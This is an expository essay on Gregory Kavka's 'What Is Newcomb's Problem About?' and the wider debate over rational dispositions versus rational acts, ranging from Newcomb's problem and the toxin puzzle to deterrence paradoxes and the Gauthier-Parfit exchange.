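# Kavka's "What Is Newcomb's Problem About?": Rational Dispositions and Rational Acts

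## What is Newcomb's problem, and what was in dispute by 1980?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one believes and wants. Someone must take either one box or two after a very good predictor of such choices has forecast the choice and acted on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal, a Princeton astrophysics professor, and published the first philosophical paper on it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since. In 1980 Gregory Kavka, in "What Is Newcomb's Problem About?", traced the disagreement to a conflict between rational dispositions (standing tendencies to choose) and rational acts. By then, each answer, taking one box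 or taking two, was supported by a worked-out theory of rational choice.

### The boxes and the payoffs

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone, which is one-boxing, or take both, which is two-boxing. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if he foresaw two-boxing. The chooser knows all this, and also knows that the predictor has almost always been right and that nothing will now change the contents. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if he expects the chooser to flip a coin, so the chooser gains nothing by trying to be unpredictable.

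| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's own version. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright make the thousand dollars visible because this makes the problem easier to explain without changing its structure.

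Nozick reported that almost everyone found the right choice obvious, but that people divided about evenly over which choice it was, and that many on each side thought the other side silly. Readers of *Scientific American* were less evenly split. Of the 652 who sent in answers after Martin Gardner wrote about the problem there, 483 (about 74%) said they would take one box.

### Dominance against expected utility

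Nozick's essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", describes a conflict between two rules that both seem safe. One is dominance, the rule that one should choose an act if it turns out better than its rival in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in both columns of the table, so a chooser following this rule need not consider how probable each column is.

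The other rule is to maximize expected utility: weight the value of each outcome by its probability and add up. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), had given this rule a form in which the probabilities of the states may differ from act to act. Suppose that dollars measure value and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice he is predicting. Then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
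- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

At 90% accuracy, the figure that Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing still wins by $900,000 to $101,000. In fact the predictor hardly needs any skill. Write p for his accuracy. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

1,000,000p > 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so the condition is 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, which means the predictor must be right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is so low because the prize that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the visible prize.

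The phrase "right 99% of the time" is ambiguous, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to Isaac Levi. The calculation needs the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, given that the chooser one-boxes. A track record might instead give the probability that people one-box, given that he foresaw it, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose he forecasts one-boxing for 10 people in 1,000 and two-boxing for the other 990, and that 90% of each group do as he forecast. Then 108 people one-box, and only 9 of them find the million. The expected value of one-boxing is then about $83,000, though that of two-boxing is only about $2,100. Nearly everyone who discusses the problem removes the ambiguity by stipulation.

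One response is to reject one of the rules, and Schmidtz and Wright show how dominance comes to look suspect. If we relabel the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken", neither row is better throughout, because two-boxing pays less in the first column and more in the second. Whether an act dominates therefore depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A natural repair is to trust dominance only when the probabilities of the columns do not vary with the act. They do vary in Newcomb's problem, so this repair would settle the case in favor of one-boxing.

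Nozick thought that this repair gave the wrong answer in other cases. In his example, Joe's father is either Stu or Tom, and Stu died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a leaning toward academic work. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick called it wild to decide on that basis, since Joe's career is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. A probabilistic link between an act and a state should therefore carry no weight unless the act influences the state. Nozick admitted that Joe's preference for academic life ought to be as strong a sign of the gene as the choice itself, so the choice may give him no further evidence about his risk. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the choice itself is stipulated to be correlated with the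 contents of the box.

Schmidtz and Wright accept the point about influence. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents. But if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, they would take one box, because they could not rule out some influence. This doubt explains much of one-boxing's appeal to people new to the problem. It does not address the philosophical dispute, in which committed one-boxers accept that the contents are already fixed and still decline the $1,000.

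### Two kinds of expected utility

Allan Gibbard and William Harper built Nozick's remark about influence into a theory. Their paper, which circulated as a discussion paper by Gibbard and Harper (1976), *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, before it came out in a 1978 collection, starts from the thought that a person weighing a decision asks, of each available act, what would happen if he performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, which they write with a special arrow: "A □→ O" means that if I were to do A, outcome O would come about. With D(O) for the desirability of an outcome, the two kinds of expected utility are sums over the possible outcomes:

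- V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)
- U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V uses the probability of the outcome on the supposition that the act is in fact performed, while U uses the probability that the act would lead to the outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational act maximizes V, which makes it the act that would be the best news about outcomes. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational act has the best expected causal consequences, which in Gibbard and Harper's version means that it maximizes U. The names EDT and CDT came into use later. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment contrasts the two views by what makes an option worth choosing. On EDT, it is the option's evidential connections to possible outcomes. On CDT, it is the agent's beliefs about the option's causal connections to them.

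The $990,000 and $11,000 above are V-values. For U, let q be the chooser's probability that the million is in the opaque box. Neither act would put it there or take it away, so the same q enters both sums:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000q
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. If q is 1%, one box is worth $10,000 and both are worth $11,000; if q is 99%, the values are $990,000 and $991,000. A follower of CDT who knows her own habits will put q near zero. She expects to get about $1,000, but she still takes both boxes because she thinks she would get nothing by taking only one.

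Gibbard and Harper's argument for taking two boxes depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. A one-boxer could insist that if he were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there. On that reading, U equals V and the argument fails. Gibbard and Harper therefore need a reading that holds the past fixed while the act varies. But ordinary English also allows conditionals that "backtrack" from a changed present to a changed past. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who got up at eight and can truly say that if he had got up at six he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper nonetheless lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate the sense they want, which seems right, though the stipulation only defines U and gives a one-boxer no reason to maximize it.

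Defences of taking one box had been in print well before this. *The philosopher's paradox* lists Bar-Hillel and Margalit's 1972 paper among them, and mentions Hunter and Richter (1978) as critics of causal decision theory. Hunter and Richter disputed the truth-values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper had assigned to the counterfactuals. Two-boxers have since disagreed about how best to justify their own answer. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, hold that the causal version of the dominance principle is false and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

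### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also taunted two-boxers by asking why, if two-boxing is so clever, two-boxers end up with thousands while one-boxers end up with millions. Two-boxers took the question seriously.

The taunt needs careful wording because the predictor sometimes errs, and a two-boxer then leaves with more than any one-boxer could. A character in the dialogue of *Riches and Rationality* therefore compares average winnings over many plays. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average about $990,000 and two-boxers about $11,000, the same as the V-values.

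Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded", but this doesn't show that it was rational after all. David Lewis gives the same answer on behalf of two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a 1981 article that grew out of a 1978 talk. He says they never had a choice about the million, which was not there to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", so as not to suggest that the irrational choice causes the payment.

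Lewis, a two-boxer, asks whether one-boxers also have to accept the reply, so that everyone could agree that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concludes, with regret, that they could not all agree, or at least that the obvious argument for such agreement fails.

Newcomb's predictor has been rewarding choices that are irrational by the standard of U. The argument would have him reward V-irrational choices instead. He would leave a million only when he predicts that the subject will make the V-irrational choice, whichever that is, and nothing if neither choice is V-irrational. He is as accurate as before, and the subject is at least nearly convinced that he has predicted correctly. If this story is possible, one-boxers must concede that irrationality by their own standard can be rewarded, and the taunt loses its force.

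Lewis shows that the story is inconsistent. Let C(M/A1) be the subject's credence (degree of belief) that the million is there given that he takes one box, and C(M/A2) his credence that it is there given that he takes both. The thousand is a thousandth of the million, so one-boxing has the higher V exactly when C(M/A1) exceeds C(M/A2) by more than 0.001. That leaves three possibilities.

- C(M/A1) is less than C(M/A2) + 0.001. One-boxing is then V-irrational, so the predictor rewards it, so C(M/A1) is close to 1 and C(M/A2) close to 0. But then C(M/A1) is the greater by far.
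- The two sides are equal. Neither choice is V-irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and both credences are close to 0. They then fail to differ by the required 0.001.
- C(M/A1) is greater than C(M/A2) + 0.001. Two-boxing is V-irrational, so the predictor rewards it, so C(M/A1) is close to 0 and C(M/A2) close to 1. But then C(M/A1) is the smaller.

The tie is the delicate case because the contradiction there requires the subject's remaining doubts about the predictor to be smaller than one in a thousand, though that is easy to stipulate. The failure occurs because a convincing announcement that a choice will bring a million makes that choice good news, and V-rationality requires nothing more of a choice. V-irrational people can still get rich if the money comes as a surprise, but two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can't claim to have been surprised, because they knew what to expect.

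Some who heard the argument thought a subject could escape it by reasoning, "I shall do the V-rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for me, so I should take both boxes and get my thousand." He is certain that he will not one-box, so his credence in the million given one-boxing is undefined, which blocks the first of the three contradictions. Lewis answers that anyone so certain has finished deliberating, and the distinction between V-rational and V-irrational options no longer applies to him. If he is still deliberating, he must be unsure of something about himself, most plausibly which standard of rationality he will follow, so he has no right to the premise that he will do the V-rational thing.

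Lewis calls the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently deny that the one-boxers' millions prove anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. Each side's argument relies on the view it is meant to support. The one-boxers' taunt works only if the rational choice is the one that gives the highest expected wealth, conditional on making it, which is close to a statement of EDT. The two-boxers' reply works only if one-boxing is irrational to begin with.

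### How philosophers divide now

The most recent large survey of philosophers found no consensus either. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world a hundred questions. Of the 1,071 who answered the one on Newcomb's problem, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. At comparable departments, the figures had hardly changed since the 2009 survey.

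Specialists favour two-boxing much more heavily. Among 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a tabulation of the data on a discussion forum. The group is small, and it is unclear from the figures whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers or whether two-boxers are more likely to study it.

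## What did Kavka say the dispute is about, and is the diagnosis right?

According to Kavka, one-boxers and two-boxers are right about different things. One-boxers are right that a disposition to take one box is rational to have, because the predictor rewards it, and two-boxers are right that taking both boxes is the rational act, because the reward is already either there or not when they choose. Each side argues from its own point and thinks the other denies it.

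Kavka's *What Is Newcomb's Problem about?* (1980) has no published abstract, and this report reconstructs its argument without the text. Two later papers describe a little of its content. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) refers readers to it for a discussion of taking one box "so as to necessitate" that the predictor has already put the million there. Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) cites it among works objecting that a predictor who literally foresees the choice would require backward causation, with a later event causing an earlier one. Neither author says which choice Kavka endorsed, but the objection about causation fits the diagnosis. If the choice cannot affect the prediction, the predictor must work from something already true of the chooser, and a disposition is the obvious candidate.

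### Dispositions and acts in one table

If the predictor forecasts by reading dispositions and always reads them correctly, the chooser's payoff depends on both her disposition and what she actually does.

| | Takes the opaque box only | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the one-boxer's disposition | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Has the two-boxer's disposition | $0 | $1,000 |

The one-boxer's disposition adds $1,000,000 regardless of the act, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 regardless of the disposition. A one-boxer who points out that one-boxers end up as millionaires is comparing the top left cell with the bottom right, which differ in both disposition and act. A two-boxer compares cells within a row, where the disposition is the same, because it is too late to change rows once the boxes are on the table.

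CDT supports both halves of the diagnosis. Suppose a follower of CDT hears about the game a week before the prediction and can pay to become a reliable one-boxer. Becoming one would cause the predictor to fill the box. If he is right 99% of the time, precommitment is worth up to $979,000 to her, the gap between the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. After the prediction, the disposition can only cost her $1,000, and she would pay up to that amount to be rid of it. Her choices are consistent because the two decisions have different effects. Schwarz, a firm two-boxer, calls it uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

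A reader's comment on the forum post *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* uses two scenarios to separate the two decisions. In the first, you choose before the scan between a robot that will open only the opaque box and a robot that will open both. Under both CDT and EDT, you should choose the first robot. In the second, you wake in a locked room with two boxes that the predictor filled after scanning a stranger, and under both theories you should take both boxes. If the robot is replaced with your future self and the stranger with your past self, the scenarios become the choice of a disposition before the scan and the choice of an act after it. EDT and CDT disagree only about the choice of an act after the scan, when the person choosing is the person who was scanned.

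The top row is not always better, though. Pruss (2010) imagines a dictator who kills everyone who lacks a disposition to two-box, and adds that people may be wrong about how accurate a predictor is. So whether it is rational to be a one-boxer depends on which situations one expects to face.

### Could a true one-boxer take both?

The best outcome in the table is at the top right, where someone with the one-boxer's disposition takes both boxes. Whether anyone could plan to achieve it depends on what a disposition is.

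A disposition might be a mechanism. Schwarz uses "committing" in this strong sense, in which your future self becomes an automaton that is sure to one-box and no longer makes a decision. Howard has a model of this kind, in which computer programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A fast program works out what a slow one will do and then does the same. Each earns 2 if the slow program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the slow program in effect faces Newcomb's problem. Its programmer can choose what to write, but the program cannot later depart from its code. If human dispositions were like this, the top right cell would be empty, and there would be no act at the boxes to call rational or irrational.

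Ordinary dispositions allow exceptions. A punctual person is sometimes late, and a one-boxer might take the thousand on impulse. But she could not have planned to, because a plan to look like a one-boxer and then take both boxes is a two-boxer's disposition, and a predictor who reads it correctly leaves the opaque box empty. *The philosopher's paradox*, by Hoefer, Viger and Viger, makes a related point by comparing a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. It concludes that the need for coherence over time links the choice to the prediction through a common cause, so the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. The comparison shows that a coherent chooser can't count on getting both the million and the thousand, but it is less clear that it shows anything wrong with taking the thousand if she finds that she can.

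Kavka gave his own account of why such plans fail three years later, in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). He imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind.

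You can't win the money by planning to form the intention at midnight and renege in the morning, because if you expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract forbids hypnosis, forgetting the relevant facts, and giving yourself a new reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. Kavka also rules out a solution that Newcomb's problem suggests. You might hope to learn that earlier winners were exactly the people who drank, but either you are the first to get the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

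Kavka concludes that intentions are "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act", not inner commands that one can issue at will, and that the reasons must lie in the act or its consequences. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You therefore cannot form the intention, just as you cannot believe something because you would be paid for believing it. Kavka also concludes that people judge an intention both by what it brings about and by whether the intended act is rational. When these standards conflict, "something has to give way", whether rational action, rational intention, or some other part of the agent's rationality, such as her correct belief that she need not drink to win. He notes that he made similar points about conditional intentions in a 1978 article on deterrence.

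In Newcomb's problem, the first conclusion explains why a clear-headed follower of CDT can want the one-boxer's disposition but fail to acquire it. She foresees that she will have a $1,000 reason to take both boxes and, as she sees it, no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Unless someone binds her to take one box, or she changes her mind about what counts as a reason, she will still be disposed to take both. The second conclusion comes close to the 1980 diagnosis, but is about intentions rather than dispositions. It is the best evidence in Kavka's own words for reading the earlier article this way, though it concerns a different puzzle.

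### Nozick's rival diagnosis

Robert Nozick returned to the problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) and explained the disagreement without dispositions. On this account, the evidential and causal principles both have legitimate force, and both apply to the same act at the same moment. Nozick proposed to weigh them. With V and U for evidential and causal expected utility, as before, the decision value of an act A is

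DV(A) = w_e × V(A) + w_c × U(A)

The weights measure how much force each principle has, not how likely each is to be the one correct principle. Later in the discussion, Nozick adds a third term for what an act symbolizes, but that term matters little here.

Let the weights sum to 1, let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let x be the number of dollars in the transparent box. Taking both boxes has the higher U by x. Taking one has the higher V by 980,000 − x. One-boxing therefore has the higher decision value when

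w_e × (980,000 − x) > (1 − w_e) × x

which simplifies to w_e > x / 980,000. With the usual $1,000, a chooser who gives the evidential principle a weight of just over 0.001 will take one box. With $1 in the transparent box, a weight of about one in a million is enough, and with $900,000 it takes about 0.92. Someone who weighs the principles equally takes one box until the visible sum reaches $490,000 and takes both above that.

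Nozick had noticed that people change their answers in this way when the sums change, but Kavka's diagnosis does not predict it. At $900,000, the one-boxer's disposition is still the better one to have, by $990,000 to $910,000, and taking both is still the better act. Anyone who was answering just one of the two questions should therefore give the same answer as before.

Another variation, in which both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million, counts against Nozick. Taking both boxes now has the higher U and the higher V, so no weighting of the two favours leaving the thousand. But when Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box in this version. Few of them followed EDT. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million will be there, which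 is a reason to have the disposition to take one box. This is one teacher's report of one class, but these students reasoned as Kavka's diagnosis says one-boxers do.

### One-boxers who defend the act

Many one-boxers would reject the diagnosis because they hold that one-boxing itself is rational. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, attributes to members of the LessWrong forum the assumption that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. Chappell's main example is a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, about Rachel, who two-boxes, and Irene, who one-boxes. Yudkowsky says that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, and that rational people never envy other people's mere choices. Chappell answers that Rachel envies Irene's disposition rather than her choice, because Rachel wishes she had the disposition to one-box, so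 that the million would be there, and could then surprise everyone by taking both boxes.

The reply is correct about what Rachel wants if she follows CDT. But it also shows that the distinction does little to settle the dispute, since both sides accept that the disposition is worth having and still disagree about the act. Two-boxers had already built the distinction into their own argument. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes them as granting that the predictor rewards "people with irrational dispositions". A one-boxer who accepted Kavka's diagnosis as stated would concede the point about the act, which is what the two-boxer cares about.

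Other defences of one-boxing don't mention dispositions. *Two-boxing is irrational* looks for an aim that could justify two-boxing to someone who has already decided on it. She expects only the thousand, so her only remaining aim is to get more than she would have got by one-boxing, which the paper does not accept as an intelligible aim. Terence Horgan, whose argument Craig sets out, reasons that because the chooser is nearly certain the predictor is right, she should ignore the possibilities in which he errs and compare taking both boxes and getting $1,000 with taking one and getting $1,000,000. Horgan later conceded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently refuse to ignore those possibilities. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, even argues for one-boxing within causal decision theory, using models that represent how the chooser's beliefs,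 desires and intentions cause her act.

A case from Leslie (1991) is harder still for Kavka. The narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible. Each time, the opaque box has contained a note from a "Professor Laplace", who had foreseen the choice. Someone who chooses this way has no standing tendency on which the professor could base a prediction, so if one-boxing still seems right after all those notes, the reason cannot be the appeal of a good disposition.

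Kavka's best reply is that the diagnosis concerns the source of the conviction, which people can be wrong about. In the toxin paper he says that "confusion often reigns" when reasons for intending and reasons for acting diverge, and the undergraduates who inferred that the act was rational from the value of committing to it may be an example. He needs a different reply to Yudkowsky, who makes the same inference deliberately. There the diagnosis at least identifies the disputed premise, that a rational disposition makes the act rational too. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies the corresponding premise about intentions, holding that a rational intention to drink the toxin does not make drinking it rational. Neither reply applies to Horgan or *Two-boxing is irrational*, whose arguments do not rely on dispositions.

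### The smoking lesion

One-boxers also differ among themselves, as a standard companion case shows. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses it alongside Newcomb's problem. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion some people are born with causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Should someone who would enjoy smoking abstain?

Let the pleasure of smoking have a value of 1,000 and cancer a value of −1,000,000. Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and that 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then V is −799,000 for smoking and −50,000 for abstaining, so abstaining is the rational choice on a simple application of EDT. U is 1,000 higher for smoking, however likely the lesion is. The case has the same structure as Nozick's story of Joe and the heritable disease, with the lesion in place of the gene.

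A person who one-boxes because the disposition pays has no reason to abstain. The predictor responds to whatever disposition the chooser has when he examines her, including one she acquired last week. The lesion was there from birth, and training herself out of smoking would not remove it. The three ways of reasoning therefore give three different patterns of choice:

| | Opaque box | Million visible | Smoking lesion |
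|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the act that is the best news (EDT) | One box | Both boxes | Abstains |
| Acts on the disposition that pays | One box | One box | Smokes |
| Chooses the act with the best effects (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smokes |

Kavka's diagnosis describes the dispute between the positions in the second and third rows, but not the one between the first and third, which is about whether an act's value as evidence is a reason to perform it.

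Some defenders of EDT would dispute the top right entry. Their "tickle" defence extends Nozick's concession about Joe's preference for academic life. It holds that a chooser who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her act would give her. This would rescue EDT from its odd advice about smoking, but it also threatens one-boxing. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models of deliberation in Newcomb's problem itself and argues that the defence works in some of them, so that EDT agrees with CDT there too. An evidential one-boxer who uses the defence therefore has to rely on the stipulation that the prediction matches the choice itself.

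The diagnosis still doesn't account for her. A defender of Kavka can at best restrict it to the one-boxers in the second row, who may well be the majority outside philosophy if Schwarz's students are typical.

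## If it is rational to have a disposition, is it rational to act on it?

Someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has good reason to become a one-boxer. Whether she then has good reason to leave the thousand dollars behind depends on whether a rational disposition makes acting on it rational too. David Gauthier thought that it does. Derek Parfit disagreed in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), where he held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. They argued mostly about promises and threats.

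### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, published two years before his article on Newcomb's problem, Kavka (1978) described a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders fear that spies would expose a bluff, so they must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, they would have conclusive moral reasons to hold back, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

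Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one when he reasonably and correctly believes that:

- to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs;
- this intention would very likely prevent the offence;
- the offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less;
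- he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Forming the intention to retaliate seems right, because it will very likely save millions of lives and the retaliation will never happen. Yet most people accept what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle fails here because it judges an intention only by the intended act. This is usually harmless, since most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also has "autonomous effects", because it changes what the opponent does whether or not anyone carries it out.

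However, a good and rational leader cannot form the intention. A good leader treats the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and a rational leader who treats them as conclusive is not disposed to retaliate. He could pledge to retaliate, but that would only be an attempt to form the intention. A vengeful leader could form it, so there are right acts that a good person cannot perform. The good leader's remaining option is to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that leaves him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka argues that he ought to try, though most people think it wrong to make oneself less virtuous. By the same reasoning, leaders who are already vengeful enough to deter an attack ought not to reform.

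Kavka's explanation is that an intention is part of two acts. It ends the act of forming the intention and begins the intended act, and one can assess it by the reasons for either. The two assessments usually agree, but in a special deterrent situation, the disposition that furthers the agent's aims is "at the same time irrational in an equally important sense", because it conflicts with his own view of what he has reason to do. Kavka did not claim to have reconciled the two assessments.

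### Gauthier's constrained maximization

Gauthier thought that a better account of rationality would remove the conflict. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers who would each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen first. He would like to assure his neighbour that he will return her help, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping her once his own harvest is in. If she can foresee this, she leaves him to harvest alone, and both do worse than if they had worked together.

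The story is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Gauthier's solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was constrained maximization. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) describes a constrained maximizer as someone disposed to cooperate with people who share her disposition and to defect against others. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the best expected results for herself. The constrained maximizer does better because her disposition induces others like her to cooperate.

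Parfit objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and then cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning others can sometimes see what they really intend.

How well others need to see depends on the payoffs. Suppose the first farmer values getting help without returning it at 3, mutual help at 2 and harvesting alone at 1. His neighbour reads his intentions correctly with probability r, and helps only if she thinks he will reciprocate. His expected payoffs are then:

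- Sincere: 2r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + r
- Insincere: 1r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Sincerity is beneficial when r is above two thirds. The neighbour plays the part of Newcomb's predictor, but the disposition is beneficial only if she is more accurate than the predictor needs to be.

A follower of CDT can accept all of this as a reason to become trustworthy. Gauthier goes further and judges acts by the dispositions they come from. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes his slogan, "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". On his view, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Parfit calls this view G and contrasts it with S, the Self-interest Theory, which says an act is rational if its expected results are best for the agent. S and G agree about which dispositions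 to acquire and disagree only about whether it is rational to act on them when another act would be better for the agent.

Gauthier applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence in 1984. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs one of his arguments: it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and so retaliating is rational. Kavka shared the second premise but concluded that a rational agent cannot directly form the intention. MacIntosh remarks that Gauthier seems to infer that something is true from the fact that we would benefit if it were.

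In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier defends the inference by denying that rational acts are like true beliefs. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone reasons, but he thinks particular acts have no such independent standard of rationality. We deliberate to achieve our aims, so a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes our lives go best, counting the help that others give us because we deliberate that way. On the orthodox view, a rational person sometimes has to find a way around her own rationality. This is Gauthier's best argument, because it gives a reason for judging acts by the deliberation behind them. But someone who already judges each act by its own consequences will not accept that acts lack an independent standard.

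### Lewis's separate judgments

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sides with Kavka. Gauthier had argued that people who accept deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis sees no inconsistency in judging that forming the intention today is right and that retaliating tomorrow would be wrong, because these are different acts, even though the first might cause the second.

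Parfit adds that a deterrent policy requires only the intention to retaliate, and if the policy succeeds, nobody retaliates. Other useful dispositions do lead to acts that leave the agent worse off, but their benefits come from the disposition, and Parfit calls the acts "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

Lewis also considers an argument on Gauthier's side. An intention seems to include a desire to do what one intends, so anyone who managed to implant the intention to retaliate in themselves would want to retaliate, and doing so would then be rational. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would serve one desire that does not fit with the agent's others.

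Kavka doubts that real nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. After an attack, no commander could know that the country was beyond saving and that a counterattack could achieve only vengeance. Some counterattacks might still serve a purpose, and intending to launch only those would deter an enemy well enough. Uncertainty does not help a one-boxer in the same way, because the case for taking both boxes is the same whatever the opaque box contains.

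### Parfit's threats and the robber

Parfit's objections turn on dispositions that were good to acquire but are bad to act on. He begins with the principle that Gauthier first assumed:

(A) If we acquired a disposition because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One of them keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. According to (A), it is rational for the victim to refuse, even though he knows refusing will kill him.

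Gauthier accepted this conclusion at first but later moved to a weaker principle:

(B) If we have reason to believe that we made our lives go better by acquiring a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Because the fatal threat shows that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, (B) no longer supports refusing. Parfit therefore changes the story. The disposition once saved the victim's life, so acquiring it was worthwhile even if it kills him now. A rescue party has also just landed, so if he hands over the coconut he will soon be free. (B) still implies that it is rational to refuse. Parfit sees some appeal in staying true to a commitment when one has benefited from other people's trust, but very little in dying for a habit of ignoring threats. He suggests that Gauthier would do better with a third principle:

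(C) If we have reason to believe that having a disposition is making our lives go better now, it is rational to act on the disposition.

This deals with the island case but undermines Gauthier's argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps us while we are negotiating. But when we could break a promise quickly and secretly, we would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to do so, and (C) implies that breaking the promise would then be rational.

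*Preference's Progress* makes a similar argument. Once the other person has cooperated, the most advantageous disposition is to defect. If a constrained maximizer can drop her disposition then, she has reason to, and others who foresee this will not cooperate with her. If she can't drop it, it makes her cooperate without giving her a reason to. MacIntosh proposes that she instead change her preferences so that she prefers cooperating with people who have suitable preferences. Cooperating would then be rational in the ordinary way. The proposal resembles the self-corruption in Kavka's deterrence paper, except that MacIntosh thinks the change leaves the agent fully rational.

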